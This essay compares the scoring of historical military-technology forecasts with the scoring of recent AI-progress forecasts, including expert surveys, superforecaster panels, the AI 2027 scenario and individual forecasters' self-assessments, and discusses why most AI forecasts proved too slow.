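| Liddell Hart, 1939 | Germany was unlikely to break through in France | It did in 1940 | Wrong |
| De Gaulle, 1934 | France needed armoured divisions | Defeat in 1940 supported him | Right |
| De Gaulle, 1934 | They needed professional soldiers | German conscripts managed | Wrong |
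| Martin and Bellinger, 1941 | Carriers could surprise Oahu at dawn | They did eight months later | Right |
| Martin and Bellinger, 1941 | Defenders would have all day to find the carriers | They never found them | Wrong |

The more useful forecasts tended to include a mechanism, such as the longer reach of aircraft, and to state checkable conditions. The people who made them were also closer to test results. Sims drew on the college's work and British experience, the 1928 author explained why gunnery practice against towed targets made the guns look more effective than they were, and Martin and Bellinger knew how many planes they had.

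But Douhet had a mechanism and plenty of numbers, and the 1928 author misjudged the size of carriers using the same reasoning that served him well elsewhere. Mitchell was good at finding faults in other people's tests. He complained in 1925 that an airship had towed one gunnery target at 33 miles an hour, at a known height and in daylight. Martin and Bellinger also had the advantage of looking only months ahead.

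With so few forecasters, chance could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose four of five forecasters who gave a mechanism were right, and two of five who gave none were right. If giving a mechanism made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about 26% of the time.

### The cost of being early

Naval Gazing's *Fighting the Last War* (2025) argues that what matters in defence policy is "being right at the right time". Under the Washington treaty, a battleship normally served for twenty years before being replaced, so a navy that gave up battleships in 1921 would have gone without them for about a ship's lifetime before Mitchell was right.

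In 1936 a British parliamentary committee compared the risks of continuing to build battleships and of stopping. If Britain kept building them and the airmen were right, it would "have wasted money", but if it stopped and they were wrong, it would have "lost the Empire". The committee was right that the second error was worse, but it underestimated the first, because the same money could have bought carriers or convoy escorts. The *Prince of Wales*, a battleship that Britain began the following year, helped to damage the *Bismarck* in May 1941, but Japanese aircraft sank it and another ship off Malaya that December.

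### Forgotten prophets

The U.S. Naval Institute (April 1942) observed that supporters of air power saw "complete vindication" in the losses of the previous December. *This Army Pilot Proved Airplanes Could Sink Battleships and Predicted Pearl Harbor* (2025) still holds that Pearl Harbor vindicated Mitchell, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Brig. Gen. William "Billy" Mitchell* quotes his prediction of a 7:30 attack under the heading "Billy Mitchell the Prophet". Readers who know what happened notice the predicted hour and overlook the submarines full of crates in the same forecast.

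The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, now called hindsight bias, in experiments published in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were told that one outcome had happened rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

People also remember forecasts selectively. Bywater was one of many writers who imagined a Pacific war. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor, 1899* (2024) describes a children's story in which Japan seizes Pearl Harbor with a single remarkable cruiser. American Heritage also mentions a German novel of 1908 in which the American commander, a General MacArthur, is defeated but later drives the Japanese into the sea.

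Suppose that 100 writers each make ten guesses about a future war, and that each guess has a one in ten chance of being right. Each writer has about a 1.3% chance of getting four or more right. But there is about a 72% chance that at least one of the 100 will do so, and people will reprint that writer's book.

People seldom reprint failed forecasts. Meilinger notes that Italy was still spending 75% of its aviation budget on airships in 1914. William Moffett backed the US Navy's airships as well as its carriers. In 1942, Time's *Are the Carriers Going* asked whether land-based aircraft would soon make the carrier as obsolete as the battleship. Naval Gazing also cites 1960s predictions that missiles had doomed surface ships, and expects that if that ever happens, people will call someone from 1967 a prophet.

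### Scoring a whole set of forecasts

Researchers can reduce selection bias by choosing forecasts before knowing how they turned out, or at least by scoring every claim in a defined set. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tried the second approach. The two US Army scientists searched for works from the 1990s that described war in 2020. They chose five, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer, and extracted 81 statements about ground warfare, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

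Ten senior Army scientists independently judged the forecasts in fields they knew. A forecast counted as fully true if the system existed, in any advanced country, as a tested prototype, a product for sale or equipment in at least experimental use. Partly true forecasts earned part of a point. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges.

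The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information, such as sensors, communications and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical effects, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. An earlier study by Richard Albright found a similar split in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. He suggested that computing and communications were easier to predict because their costs were already falling steadily.

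Other studies have produced much lower scores with stricter rules. Fye and colleagues, whom Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Fye's team required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. Bywater's forecast fails that test, because he looked six years ahead to 1931 and so had a margin of only about two years. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, so they did not penalize forecasts for being too cautious about the date.

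They also made the forecasts easier to score by removing caveats and dropping statements too vague to judge. Changing "possible, if research succeeds" to "will be available" could make a careful forecaster look wrong. They did not compare the experts with a simple rival method, and some forecasts were easy. One was that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks targets for guided weapons, and the US Air Force had fitted one to a Predator by 1999.

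They also scored whether a machine would exist, not what it would do to a war. That rule would favor Douhet, because bombers could destroy a city by 1945 and his mistake about how civilians would react would not count against him.

Kott and Perconti see a more serious limitation in their not having counted important technologies that arrived without any of the forecasters predicting them. If forecasters name 100 technologies and 76 arrive, their accuracy is 76%. It is still 76% if another 76 arrive that they never mentioned, although they then foresaw only half of what a future enemy might use.

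## Forecasts of AI progress and how they scored

Kott and Perconti scored forecasts that were about twenty years old. Readers can check many AI forecasts within a year or two, while the forecasters are still making new ones.

The earliest forecasts of AI progress were mostly too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016) collected them for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 59% expected machines with adult human intelligence within fifty years, a period that ended in 2022.

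Muehlhauser also warns that later writers exaggerate the early hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky said the reporter had made this up. After about 1973 few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the failed forecasts. In the 2020s most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress.

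### Surveys of researchers

In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would reach various milestones. Their median estimate for solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

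It happened 21 months after the survey, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Computers checked both proofs step by step.

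A median year does not show how surprised the researchers should have been. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains how earlier surveys in the series arrived at their dates. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Analysts then use judgment both in fitting a smooth curve to each set of answers and in combining the curves. A combined curve that reaches 50% in 2054 might give AI a 5% chance of succeeding by 2026 or only a 0.5% chance, which would make success by then much more surprising.

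An earlier survey in the series did better. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with events about six years later, after ChatGPT's release, and judged them "just right" overall. So AI researchers don't always underestimate progress, and they may forecast well until it speeds up beyond the pace they are used to.

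### Panels of experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel whose forecasts can be scored more closely because it repeats its surveys and asks how likely events are by fixed dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes monthly surveys of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts).

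LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. AI did one or the other about a year after the survey.

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone does not prove the experts wrong. But it does favour anyone who said 50% over them, by a likelihood ratio of 5. The wording of a question also affects when it resolves. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it can stay open for years after a proof settles LEAP's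 question.

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress in mathematics and programming. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Only 23% of the experts expected models to saturate it by the end of 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

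Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, a panel forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

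Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (recent monthly revenue times twelve) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) found that it had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion by August.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts did better but also underestimated it. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* similarly finds that participants in an older tournament, held in 2022, underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on political questions, where expecting little change is often right, and that habit may have made their AI forecasts worse. They seem to be adjusting, since in spring 2026 their median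 date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

Superforecasters were also slow to expect competition from AI. In a LEAP survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human mark on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, by 2028. By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably matched it. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that this comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation, because the institute had last collected human forecasts for the test in 2024.

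### A group that expected fast progress

People who follow AI closely did much better on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people, whom it found mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their results:

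| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
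| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but some of the group answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before this announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. People who answered afterwards raised their forecasts a lot, so the final median partly reflects how well people updated after a surprise.

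The starting revenue figure was a few months old, which made the forecasts somewhat too low. Epoch AI calculates that tripling an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew almost fivefold.

### Grading a scenario

A scenario describes how events might unfold, so whoever grades it has to decide how to compare many linked claims with reality. In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, machines become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The scenario included enough dated numbers for the group to grade it.

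In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each of the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 a speed. A speed of 1 means that real progress was as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall speed at about 0.65, so a change that took 12 months in the scenario took about 18 in reality. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 0.75. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

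The individual predictions in *AI 2027* varied in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

The time-horizon forecast has two scores because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the line on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a central model run that the authors had meant to plot. Readers in 2025 saw only the faster line, so 0.66 is the fair score for the published forecast, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the authors' method.

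Authors who grade their own forecasts have an interest in the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging categories of prediction and a more favorable 75% by averaging individual predictions. They led with the lower figure, arguing that the higher one was a worse guide.

Their later forecasts turned out too slow on a measure that matters a great deal to the story, how much AI speeds up AI research. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.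 METR's estimate is rough, but if it is even nearly right, *AI 2027* was too slow on this measure, though it was too fast on most of its 2025 numbers.

### Two people who scored themselves

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours.

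Cotra (2026) gave up this forecast seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February, and she no longer thought it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours.

The 12-hour figure alone would not have justified such a large change, because its uncertainty range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on two other observations. METR estimated that 19 tasks in its set would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also completed some very precisely described projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. METR may not have long enough tasks to settle her original forecast.

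Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked his own forecasts alongside those of other groups in October 2026. As a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. Of his five formal forecasts on other subjects, he counts three within his stated ranges and says the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, for which his median was $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026.

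Todd finds that few people other than company leaders were too optimistic, and that the leaders were only slightly so. He suggests that when a leader forecast something in six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

### Why so many forecasts were slow

Todd says he made his early mistakes partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether this would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The same reason probably applies to other forecasters.

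If the best model has a five-hour horizon in January and that horizon doubles every seven months, it will be about 16 hours a year later. If it doubles every four months, it will be 40 hours. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months gets 23 hours, close to Cotra's 24.

Such a compromise is a reasonable single guess, but neither trend leads to it. A forecaster who thinks the trends equally likely should expect either about 16 hours or about 40, and keep checking which trend is holding. After six months the slow trend gives 9 hours and the fast one 14, so even a noisy measurement can start to tell them apart. For example, in April 2026 new measurements led Daniel Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland to cut his to 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

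People also hesitate to follow a trend to a result that seems absurd. On LessWrong, where *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also appeared, a reader asked about revenue. Someone replied that straight lines on a graph put Anthropic at $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and OpenAI at $60 billion, but found this hard to imagine because Anthropic had less computing power. By the end of July, Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion a year.

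Todd's other reason is that he read benchmark scores on a straight scale, where going from 2% to 4% looks like a small step. Odds give a better picture:

| Change in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 to 98 | 4 to 96 | 2.04 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 to 90 | 20 to 80 | 2.25 |
| 10% to 12% | 10 to 90 | 12 to 88 | 1.23 |

By this measure a move from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. If a model's odds keep doubling at a steady rate, its score creeps up at first and then shoots through the middle:

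| Doublings of the odds | Score | Score if it rose two points each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 6 | 57% | 14% |
| 8 | 84% | 18% |

When scores are low, a few problems can account for a large gap in percentages, as with the LEAP forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro. The test had only 15 hard problems, and the best models had each solved one when the panel answered. The panel's forecast of 14% by the end of 2026 amounted to about two problems, and the model that scored 33% had solved five.

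The FrontierMath score rose from 24% to 40% during 2025, which roughly doubled the odds. Another doubling would have given about 58% at the end of 2026, and another 16 percentage points would have given 56%, since the two scales hardly differ for mid-range scores. The actual score was 94% by September 2026, and the odds had multiplied by more than 20 in nine months. A forecast from the 2025 trend would have been far too low on either scale, so the choice of scale does not explain the miss.

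Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* had hinted at further progress. It reported that the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, but that 57% had been solved at least once by at least one model. A later model may reliably solve problems that earlier ones solve only occasionally.

### Where caution was right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by 2026, and Todd agrees they were right. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, and called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued and named AI as a possible cause, so the employment forecast is less clearly right than the growth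 forecast.

Forecasters have misjudged the gap between AI capability and its economic effects before. In an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. A model can improve quickly on tests while employers take years to reorganize their work around it. The time horizons Naam calculated from company records are far shorter than those from benchmarks, which suggests that the models also cause some of the delay. Revenue, however, has grown faster than even the optimists expected. Customers can pay for AI well before it measurably raises national output, and even $105 billion is tiny beside an economy of about $30 trillion.

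Several prominent people have also made confident forecasts that did not come true on time. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists 11 well-known predictions, five of which had fallen due by September. Only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four were that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), that agents would join the workforce that year (Sam Altman of OpenAI), that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year (Elon Musk) and that AI would make radiologists obsolete (the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton).

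The ledger's one in five and Todd's "only a little" can both be right because they follow different rules. If a leader forecasts something in six months and it takes 15, the forecast counts as a miss in the ledger but as slightly early by Todd's rules. The ledger is also made up of the most attention-getting predictions, and bold claims with near dates are the most likely to both get attention and be wrong. Amodei's forecast about code was more early than wrong, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

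A leader who predicts something in six months is off by a factor of three if it takes 18. The researchers in the 2024 survey expected a result to take about 29 years, and it took 21 months, so they were off by a factor of about 17. A government that planned around the leaders' dates would have prepared a year too early for some things, while one that planned around the researchers' dates would have had no plan for AI mathematics.

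### Skill, position or luck

Leaders of AI companies see models months before the public does and know how much computing power they have bought, which helps most with forecasts a few months ahead. They also have products to sell, which may explain why their forecasts tend to be early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that its members expect much slower progress than the leaders describe. Part of that difference may come from information the panel lacks, and part from the leaders' interest in exciting investors. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) should help separate the two, because it collected forecasts from employees of AI companies as well as academic economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public.

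A forecaster's position does not explain every good forecast. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, who had long since stepped down as Google's chief executive, predicted the advances in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But many people made bold forecasts that year, and people now remember Schmidt's because it came true, as they did with Bywater's.

Luck is hard to rule out because AI forecasts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose somebody who knows nothing always bets on fast progress, and the chance of a fast year is 50%. This person would have about a 3% chance of being right on all of five benchmarks if they moved independently (0.5⁵), but close to a 50% chance if one trend drove all five. A run of correct forecasts about AI from 2025 and 2026 is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than an equally long run on unrelated subjects.

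Epoch AI found that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who did not. The less optimistic group scored slightly higher, by a margin that chance could explain.

Cotra's third place out of 421 is better evidence of skill, because she was competing against people with similar views. Even so, she underestimated the pace of progress a few weeks into the next year. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, though he is judging himself over less than a year.

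In November 2026, everyone who wrote *AI 2027* forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, so that forecast can be scored soon. They define a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August they disagreed more about an easier milestone, AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.
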